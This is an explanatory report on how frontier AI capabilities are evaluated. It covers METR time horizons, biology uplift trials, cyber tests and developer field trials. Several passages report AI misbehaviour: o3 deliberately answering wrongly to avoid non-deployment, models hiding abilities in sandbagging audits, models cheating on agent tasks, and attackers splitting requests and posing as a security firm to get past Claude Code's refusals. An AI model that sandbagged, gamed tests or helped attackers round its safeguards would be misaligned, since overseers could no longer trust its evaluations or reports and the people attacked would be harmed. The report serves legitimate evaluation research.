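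The result measures how hard the tasks are, though people often misread it as how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than people do. The human times come from people who are new to the task, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a freelancer or new employee who has never seen the project.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes in March 2025 and found that the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR has estimated faster recent growth, with a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

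### Somewhere between 5 and 66 hours

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model might therefore complete only half of the tasks that take a person a working day, or as many as half of those that take more than a working week.

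The interval is so wide because the model had nearly saturated the test. METR can easily find where the curve crosses 50% when a model passes many shorter tasks and fails many longer ones. But it had only 19 software engineering tasks that it estimated would take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws random samples from its tasks and results and fits the curve again. When a sample leaves out several of the tasks that the model failed, few failures remain to lower the curve, and the estimated horizon rises sharply. The interval therefore extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

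The low-probability end of the curve matters most for ruling out a danger, because an attacker may be content with one success in ten, but it is also where the data is thinnest. METR estimates Opus 4.6's 80% horizon at about 70 minutes, which together with its 50% horizon of 12 hours implies a β of about 0.6. Taken literally, that curve gives the model a 10% chance on tasks of more than 450 hours. This figure is unreliable because METR had no task longer than 30 hours. For the same reason, these results can't show that the model's chance on such a task is low.

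Models had already completed some projects that would take a person far longer than 12 hours. Cotra pointed to AI agents that had spent what would be weeks or months of human work writing a web browser and a compiler, which turns program code into instructions a computer can run. The results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually precise, but she thought the agents' horizon on work of that kind already exceeded 100 hours. The same abilities can therefore look much weaker or stronger depending on how the task is set. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

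### What the statistical critiques change

As models approached the top of the test, METR's estimates depended more on how it analysed the results. In March 2026 it fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons, and the correction lowered some of them by up to 20%. In a note that month, METR (2026) tried other reasonable methods, which would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise some 80% horizons by up to 100%.

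In one of these experiments, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Under the fitting method, a strong model should succeed almost every time on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point toward longer tasks. Without those failures, the curve could be steeper. A January note by METR (2026) described a similar effect, in which better results on hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon.

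The choice of tasks made an even larger difference. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. When METR used only the private tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR thought the drop probably reflected the model's strength on a handful of public optimisation problems. If so, those few problems accounted for 40% of the estimate.

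The human times are also uncertain. METR estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. It had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The estimates for the longest tasks are likely to be too high, because the highest values in noisy data usually are. A rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40%, though METR said the true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

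Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains in ability. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time and found that it barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their own scores for each AI system's overall ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's horizons. This supports METR's ranking of the systems and the rapid growth it found, but no one knows whether the relation between time and difficulty will hold for tasks longer than those now in the set.

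ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty about human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised them by 28–47%, and they would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently off by as much as people usually differ from one another. Even the trend is a poor guide to the future, according to *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, in which four statistical models fit the past data equally well but disagree strongly about what comes next.

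Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that models have far shorter time horizons on real work than METR's measure suggests. He used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their models' performance on tasks inside the companies. At 80% success, OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes, while an extrapolation of METR's measure for September 2026 gave 26.7 hours, 133 times as long. Naam derived the longer figure from a general index of AI ability, so it isn't a METR measurement. Models with a short horizon on a research company's messy projects could also have a long one on work with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer.

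Most of these critiques don't undermine the finding of rapid growth, but they do cast doubt on the horizon estimated for any particular model. That uncertainty is a modest problem for judging whether AI is advancing, but a serious one for a developer that has to know whether its newest model is above or below a threshold.

### Anthropic asks its researchers

Anthropic faced this problem with the same model. Its policy at the time had a threshold for AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. Automated tests had ruled this out for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated them, so Anthropic asked 16 of its own researchers whether the model could do that job. They said it could not, and the company concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.

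The researchers had evidence that no benchmark could provide, because they had used Anthropic's models on long, poorly defined projects and seen where the models went wrong. But they worked for the company whose product they were judging, and outsiders couldn't check their reasoning as they could check a test. They could also have shared blind spots. If nobody at Anthropic had yet found a good way to organise a team of AI agents, for example, all 16 might have underestimated the model. Surveying 1,600 researchers would have measured opinion more precisely, but it wouldn't have corrected a mistake they all shared.

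Anthropic has since replaced that threshold with the one based on a doubling in the speed of AI progress. In early November 2026, the company said in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) compared the policy with METR's investigation of Anthropic's research and thought the company had already crossed the threshold. Nine months earlier, the question had been whether anyone could rule out the capability.

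### Models that recognise a test

Estimating a model's capability from its failures also assumes that the model is trying to succeed. That assumption became less safe in 2025 and 2026 because models got better at recognising when someone is testing them (evaluation awareness), and researchers caught some of them sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. In February 2026, Apollo Research examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and found no gross misbehaviour. But because the model said so often that it was being tested, Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment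 without much more work.

Apollo was studying propensity, where evaluation awareness is a problem because a model might behave well only when it thinks someone is watching. Evaluation awareness is less of a problem for capability tests, because a model that recognises a test may try its best, as training has rewarded it for doing. Its score is misleading only if it also has a reason to do badly.

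In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo showed that a model could sandbag, or underperform on purpose, when it had a reason to. In one of their tests, OpenAI's o3 came across a document stating that the company would not deploy a model that did too well in chemistry. In some trials, it then deliberately gave wrong answers. The researchers had built this incentive into an artificial situation, so the result is weak evidence that models sandbag in ordinary tests. But it did show that a model could work out for itself when a low score would serve it. A year earlier, Goemans and colleagues had thought it very unlikely that models could sandbag at all. In its February progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that capable models may moderate their performance on evaluations and said that it watches for this.

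Adding more attempts doesn't help if a model is deliberately underperforming, because it can fail 30,000 attempts as easily as 60. The most promising remedy is further training. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team at the UK AI Security Institute built several models, some of which hid their abilities, and a second team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. However, training the models further on a single correct example of a task consistently restored the hidden performance. This training sometimes improved the other models too, so it was less useful for identifying which models had been hiding their abilities.

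This remedy works only if evaluators have a correct example to show the model. They have plenty for known kinds of cyberattack. For a task that no person can do, they would have to reward the model for its own successes, and if it never tries its best approach, they have no successes to reward. The first team also deliberately built sandbagging into ordinary-sized models, and a model that had developed it during training might be harder to change.

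### Longer tasks and wider margins

The most direct way to deal with saturation is to write harder tests. METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, the top of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But Opus 4.6 came out days later, and the top of its interval was about 5.5 times its central estimate.

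METR tried again in November with tasks far longer than those in its earlier set, and reported the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months. With the new tasks, METR could measure models that it could no longer tell apart using the old ones.

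The update also included work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its researchers found none of the results clearly useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter for automated AI research, which involves deciding what to study as well as writing code. They are some of the best recent evidence of a limit on what leading models can do, but they come from particular set-ups and models, and no measure like the time horizon shows how close the models came to succeeding.

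Harder tests take a lot of time and money. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist labour, not counting failed attempts or writing the tasks, and could easily cost more than $1 million. That expense is small for a leading developer, which can spend far more on a single model, but large for a nonprofit. Money also can't do much to shorten the time a person needs for a 32-hour task, and models may saturate the new tasks before the test is finished.

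Cotra raised a deeper problem, which is that very long tasks may not require a distinct kind of ability. Debugging one fault is a single piece of work that two people can't easily share, but a year-long software project is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. If so, a model that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of almost any size by dividing them among copies of itself. She doubted that this would fully work, because dividing up a large project well may itself take weeks of skilled effort. Even so, a developer can't assume that a model with a horizon of a week or two couldn't complete a project that would take a person a year.

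Developers can also leave a wider safety margin. Suppose a developer decides that an 80-hour horizon would be dangerous and sets its alarm at 20 hours. If horizons double every four months, the developer should have about eight months between the two. But the margin also has to cover measurement error, which can use up much of it. Opus 4.6's central estimate of 12 hours would not have set off the alarm, although the top of its interval was more than 60 hours.

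Progress is also uneven, so the margin that looks sufficient can change a great deal in a few weeks. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its estimated time horizon. Steady doubling every four months would have produced an increase of about 54% over that period. In January, Cotra forecast that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, but by early March she had raised this to more than 100 hours. METR's November result fell between the two forecasts if a working week means 40 hours, though it came from a different set of tasks.

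### Acting without proof

A developer can strengthen safeguards when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, without first proving that the model has it. OpenAI did this with Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026. Under this rule, the doubt that remains after 60 failures is a reason not to release the model without protections. The rule also partly answers Barnett and Thiergart's objection to relying on good results.

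The strength of the rule depends on how it defines ruling out a capability. If the company can choose the definition after seeing the results, it has a commercial reason to conclude that the capability has been ruled out. A stricter version would fix the standard in advance and apply it to the top of the confidence interval. With a threshold of 40 hours, Opus 4.5 would have passed, since the top of its interval was about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 would have needed the stronger safeguards because its interval reached 66 hours, even though its central estimate was only 12 hours. Since an imprecise measurement could trigger the stronger safeguards, the developer would have a reason to pay for better tests.

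It would also produce false alarms. As tests saturate, there will be more and more capabilities that developers can't rule out, including some that their models don't have. Most companies can accept having to filter dangerous questions in response, but they will be under much more pressure to declare a capability ruled out if the alternative is halting development. A confidence interval also accounts only for chance in the selection of tasks and the outcomes of the attempts. It doesn't account for a model that was holding back or for a better set-up that somebody discovers after release, so the developer would still need to look for sandbagging and repeat its tests as people learn to get more out of the model.

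## Do test scores predict real-world harm?

Test scores predict harm better when the test closely resembles the harmful activity. They are fairly good predictors for much of cybersecurity, because evaluators can give a model real software and see whether it finds real flaws. Scores are weak predictors in biology, where evaluators mostly ask questions and grade written plans. Tests of autonomous work fall somewhere in between.

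### What a virology score measures

Models surpassed human experts on biology question sets in early 2025. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The models' lead has grown since. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 models on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. A model called Beam tied for third with DeepSeek V4 Pro at 52%, while the human experts scored 21%. On a second test, all 13 models beat the experts, and the top five scored within one percentage point of each other.

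The same report describes the first test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish. To turn knowledge into a weapon, someone also has to obtain materials, notice when the model is wrong and do delicate work by hand. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* adds that existing benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, while ordinary laboratory work is full of failed experiments and conflicting observations. Working scientists seem to have noticed the difference, since a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, described in Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

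### Uplift studies in biology

Uplift studies test whether a model's knowledge helps people succeed at a task. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) was the largest of its kind at the time. OpenAI gave all participants internet access and gave half of them GPT-4 as well. Experts then marked their written answers to five tasks, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon.

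Developers have since run their own trials. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 included trials on acquiring biological weapons, and the results did not let the company rule out a higher level of risk. In later trials, Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background to write a full laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders counted "critical failures", mistakes that would each ruin the procedure. In June 2026, Anthropic tested teams using Claude Mythos 5.

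Two studies of novices came out in February 2026. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the novices worked only at a computer. The other study was the eight-week trial run with Active Site, in which they worked in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* as the largest and longest trial of that kind.

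| Study | Participants | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Internet with or without GPT-4, up to 5 hours | Accuracy of written answers, out of 10 | Biologists up 0.88, students up 0.25; neither statistically significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 and April 2026 | 21 and 28 PhD-level biologists | Internet only or a Claude model, 16 hours | Critical failures in a protocol, out of 18 | Averages of 5.6 with Opus 4.5, 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview; no complete protocol |
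| Anthropic, June 2026 | Five three-person teams of non-experts | All used Mythos 5 | Quality of a plan for a catastrophe | Moderate to high help by the teams' own account; critical gaps in every plan |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Six two-person teams | Specialists against generalists, all with Mythos 5 | Quality of a plan to protect a crop from disease | Two of three generalist teams beat all the specialists |
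| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, February 2026 | Novices | Internet only or several models | Accuracy on eight sets of computer-based tasks | 4.16 times as accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 novices | Internet with or without models, eight weeks | Completion of three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% with models, 6.6% without; not statistically significant |

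The gains are large on computer tasks but hard to detect in laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that reports the 4.16-fold figure, draws the same contrast. Even on the computer tasks, novices using models did worse than the models alone, so the novices did not make full use of the models' ability.

OpenAI's result looks more than three times as large for biologists as for students, but the difference could come from refusals as much as from expertise. Only the biologists got a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. With 100 people, the study could also detect only very large effects.

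Anthropic's trials suggest that automated scores can be only loosely related to what people achieve with a model. The company runs two long virology tasks in which the model works alone. Between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the score rose from 0.79 to 0.81 on one task and from 0.91 to 0.94 on the other, while the average number of critical failures in protocols written by people using the models fell by about a third. The Opus 4.6 group did worse than the earlier Opus 4.5 group, perhaps because its members had three days instead of four to use their 16 hours.

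Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to danger. Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on the first task, below both its predecessor's score and the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers, which skipped small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and does not think the model had become less capable. A developer that relied on this score alone would have become less concerned about the model because its answers were shorter.

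An average can also mislead because an attack can succeed even if the average participant fails. Anthropic would have considered the protocol trial notable if the group using the model had averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. The group averaged 4.3, but the best protocol had only two.

Anthropic called the crop exercise the strongest single sign that a model might stand in for scarce specialists. In 16 hours, the teams produced plans that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and if specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take both top places by luck one time in five. That result would be less likely if specialists had a modest advantage, but six teams are too few to rule out such an advantage. Every team also had the model, so the exercise didn't directly measure what the model added.

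### What the novices' failure leaves open

Hong and colleagues gave novices goals but no instructions. The novices had 39 four-hour sessions in a working laboratory, chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The virus they were trying to make was harmless. The models had no safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

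Only nine people finished the three core tasks, four with models and five without. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without, and with so few finishers they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants with models did better on finer measures. They were ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that these models didn't have a large effect for these novices, though they may have helped modestly.

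In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 27% success with models and 12% without. People who knew the benchmark scores had expected models to help novices far more than they did. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the present risk after seeing the result.

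A common explanation was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the skill that comes only from doing the work. Some evidence fits this: both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, and people with models thought less of the models' help at the end than in the second week. But the models had also given bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks for one task, joining pieces of DNA. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41%.

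Choosing the pieces was a computer task rather than a manual one, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who requested materials had received correct advice and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is probably an overestimate, because the people who chose correctly may have been more skilled. Even then, more than half would have failed at the lab work. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that even this offers little protection, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

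The trial provides almost no evidence about experts. A trained biologist can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question. In June 2026, Anthropic's chemistry testers found that Mythos 5 helped them more if they had more expertise, though non-experts benefited too. Experts are also already much closer to being able to do harm, so a small gain could matter more. Nobody appears to have published a trial of experienced scientists doing hands-on laboratory work with and without AI. It would be harder to run than the novice trial, because experts are hard to recruit and success at something new is hard to define.

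In biology, a model's high score on a question set is weak evidence that a beginner could do the laboratory work with the model's help, and somewhat better evidence that a trained person could use it to write a better plan. No AI-assisted biological catastrophe has occurred, so neither inference can be checked against a real one.

### Trials of last year's models

Four new frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory. The sessions ended in August 2025, the results appeared in February 2026, and the reanalysis that changed their meaning followed that November. The trial took four people more than a year to set up and run, while a company may have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A faster team could shorten the preparation, but the cells would still need time to grow.

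METR puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark. A benchmark can be reused on each new model, but that advantage shrinks if models overtake the experts within months.

METR proposes running trials perhaps twice a year and using them to calibrate the cheap tests that developers run on every model. If a trial showed that novices gained little from a model scoring 50% on some benchmark, a developer would have more reason not to worry about the next model with that score. This depends on a given score corresponding to the same amount of help from one generation of models to the next. The novice trial gives a reason to doubt that, since later models removed a specific obstacle that the question sets had not revealed. The approach also depends on being able to tighten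 safeguards after release, which a company can do with a model it runs on its own servers but not with one whose weights anyone can download.

### Cyber tests and real intrusions

In cybersecurity, a model that writes working attack code has done much of the attacker's work itself, with no laboratory stage to follow. Evaluators can check the code on the same software that people use. Anthropic has tests based on the Firefox browser and on OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source programs for faults. A model that succeeds on such a test may have found a real flaw that needs repairing.

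In August 2025, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, allowed an unusually direct comparison between an artificial task and a real one. Seven teams entered automated systems that searched widely used open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and 18 that nobody had planted, so skill at finding artificial flaws carried over to finding real ones in the same programs.

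By spring 2026 the evidence was stronger. Anthropic at first withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release. *Claude Mythos*, a commentary on the company's report about the model, says that it would have given attackers a supply of "zero-day" exploits for every major operating system and browser. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Scores on cyber tests had risen for several models in a row before this model found real flaws. Some later models also caused accidents during cyber tests.

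Documented attacks match the test results less closely. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few decisions. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

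A capture-the-flag score would have given some warning of this, because the agent mostly combined standard hacking tools, a skill those challenges test. But the score leaves out three things that shaped the result. The attackers got past the model's refusals by splitting the work into innocent-looking pieces and posing as a security firm. The model invented some of its findings, such as passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its findings. The attackers could also try many targets at once, so a low success rate was enough.

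Nobody knows how typical this campaign was. The account comes from the company whose model the attackers used. A careful attacker would leave fewer traces, and no developer would have a record of an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private machines. Attackers may therefore have achieved more with AI than the known cases show.

High scores also don't always mean that a model can develop new kinds of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat the company's earlier models on every cyber test it describes, but that Anthropic saw no sign that it could develop novel offensive capabilities. The ability to find flaws also helps defenders fix them, so the amount of harm depends partly on whether attackers or defenders find them first. Test scores are a good guide to whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software, and a fair guide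 to whether it can help break into an ordinary organisation. They are a poor guide to whether it could cause a disaster on the scale that Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. An attacker who wanted to black out a region for weeks would need access to specialised equipment and would have to stay ahead of the people trying to restore the power, and there is little experience of such attacks, with or without AI.

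### Programmers with and without AI

The clearest case of a field result differing from a benchmark comes from software. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and had them list 246 jobs from their own projects, most of which would take an hour or two. METR then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each job. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%.

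Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was about 50 minutes that spring, so someone reading METR's chart might have expected AI to help with jobs of this length. Part of the explanation is that these developers knew the code intimately, unlike the people METR times for its horizons. They also had to explain each job to the model, wait, and check what it produced. Benchmarks usually accept code that passes automated tests, but real projects also have standards for readability and documentation. According to the title of a study listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), many code changes that pass one popular benchmark would not be accepted into the actual projects.

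Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut task time by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase) and by 4% among the 47 new ones (interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase). Both intervals include zero. METR (2026) warned that the estimates were unreliable and probably understated how much time AI saved.

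Developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had lowered the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some jobs because they feared having to do them without AI. This can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten five-hour jobs, and AI halves the time for four of them but doesn't speed up the other six. AI would save 10 of the 50 hours, or 20%, but if the developer holds back those four jobs, the trial will show no saving. Other developers ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long any one job had taken.

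METR then surveyed people instead. In results published in May 2026, respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR (2026) saw reasons to doubt the size of these gains. Its own staff, who knew how far the first trial's participants had misjudged their speed, gave the lowest figures of any group. Respondents also estimated that AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025, about when METR was measuring a slowdown among the developers in its trial. Both results could be right because the two groups did different work, but the developers in the trial had overestimated how much AI helped them.

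Benchmark gains thus overstated how much AI helped experienced developers in early 2025. By 2026, both benchmarks and developers' experience indicated that AI sped up programming, but the field trials could no longer measure by how much. The first trial can no longer reasonably be read as proof that AI doesn't speed up programmers, though it is sometimes cited that way.

Faster programming is only a proxy for the danger, which is AI that greatly speeds up the development of more powerful AI. Here too, test results have suggested more capability than other evidence has. One task in Anthropic's set of research tests is to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speedup with eight hours of skilled human work, and it reported that Mythos Preview achieved about 400-fold. The model beat the top human level on every task in the set, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence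 that it could not double the pace of AI progress.

Outside testers saw a similar split. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't find an upper limit to the model's ability. On an open-ended research task, however, the model judged poorly which measures of success and which information mattered. METR thought it probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. In an assessment published that November, METR (2026) found that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better at tasks whose answers can be checked, but still thought full automation of AI research unlikely.

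So a high score is good evidence that a model can do well-specified work, and moderate evidence that it saves skilled people time. It is weak evidence about how fast a whole research organisation will make progress, because people there also spend time choosing problems, waiting for computers and judging results. None of these studies tested whether an AI system could survive on its own outside its developer's control, and there is no field trial of that danger to compare with the test results.

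### Danger scores and general ability

If models that are better at everything also score higher on danger tests, developers might learn as much from a general index of ability. Researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, examined a version of this problem in a 2024 paper called *Safetywashing*. They collected dozens of models' scores on common benchmarks and reduced them to one number per model by principal component analysis. If *z*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *j*, the model's general score is

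*g*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

where the method picks the weights *w*ⱼ, whose squares add up to one, so that *g* spreads the models out as widely as possible. The researchers then calculated how closely each safety benchmark tracked *g*.

Many benchmarks that developers presented as measures of safety closely tracked general ability. A company could therefore make an ordinary improvement in ability look like progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Scores on questions about knowledge useful for weapons also tracked general ability, but there a higher score meant more danger. This correlation is reassuring about the test in one respect, since a more able model should know more. But it also means that the test provides little information beyond the general score when comparing a weak model with a strong one. METR similarly observed in 2026 that many benchmark scores appear highly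 correlated across different fields.

Developers usually need to compare strong models with each other, and among those the correlation between danger scores and general ability is weaker. In an invented example, a danger score has a correlation of 0.9 with general ability across all models, so general ability accounts for 81% of the variation in the score. If the spread in general ability is only a quarter as wide among the leading models, and everything else that affects the score varies as much as before, the correlation among them falls to about 0.46 and general ability accounts for only 21% of the variation. The rest could be real differences in dangerous skill or just noise.

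Recent virology scores look mixed. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.50 on the Virology Capabilities Test, and its successor, Opus 4.8, scored 0.47. Mythos 5 scored 0.56, which is 0.01 below Mythos Preview. Gaps this small could come from the style of the answers, so a developer learns little from them beyond what a general index would show.

Tests of a particular bottleneck are more informative. DNA companies screen orders for dangerous sequences, and one of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design working orders that get past the screening. Mythos 5, which scored more than twice the experts' average on virology questions, designed orders that got past at least one screening method for 2 of 10 targets. Nobody could have predicted this from the model's general ability. Human trials add the most information because they include the person using the model.

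General ability is also a poor guide to whether a model will give dangerous help when asked. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often attackers get past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, 2.9% of attempts to get help with biological weapons succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, two models released a day apart. When tested as agents on ordinary tasks, Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another new Google model, in 18.6%.

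## Have evaluation results changed what developers and governments did?

In most documented cases where evaluation results changed what a developer did, the company added safeguards because of its own tests. Evidence that a result has ever stopped a company from developing a model is much weaker. Governments have also acted. In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models after outside researchers got past the safeguards on one of them, and it asked OpenAI to hold back a model while officials examined it. Some critics therefore overstate their case when they say that outside tests have never forced a company to do anything, and that nobody has blocked, postponed or constrained a model because of one.

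The table lists the main cases. The last column is a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the result.

| Date | Result | Who produced it | Decision that followed | Probable course without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 might help novices make weapons | Anthropic | Release with stronger safeguards | Same safeguards on a later model |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent might reach High in biology | OpenAI | Release with stronger safeguards | Same safeguards within weeks |
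| Summer 2025 | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Repair within one working day | Flaws open until someone else found them |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits unknown software flaws | Anthropic | Access for selected partners only | General sale |
| June 2026 | A way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards | Researchers at Amazon | US export controls; two models withdrawn | Continued sale with an improved filter |
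| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 strong at cyber tasks but below Critical | OpenAI | Limited launch at the government's request | Broad launch in June |
| August 2026 | Astra might reach Critical in cyber | OpenAI | Release with stronger safeguards | Release with the existing ones |

### Safeguards added in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it used a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for the first time. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model was capable enough to need them. Under its policy at the time, this uncertainty was enough reason to use them.

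The new filters looked for extended help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and ignored single facts, such as the formula for sarin. Anthropic protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. One required two people to approve access, and another limited the rate of outgoing data, which made files as large as the weights slow to steal. If the weights filled one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second (both figures are invented), copying them would take more than 11 days, giving the company time to notice.

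Anthropic would probably have activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections fairly soon even without the test results. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it began preparing them while its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, because it expected a later model would. The test results therefore mostly determined when the protections took effect. The best evidence that the results mattered is that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, alongside Opus 4 but with only the older protections. A company acting out of general caution, or for publicity, could have applied the new protections to both.

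OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT Agent, the first product it classified as High in biology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that can research a topic, run code and operate a web browser. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, the system answered four of ten questions correctly on one hard biology test, compared with 1.5 for the earlier model o3. It also avoided a mistake that earlier models tended to make on a test about acquiring pathogens.

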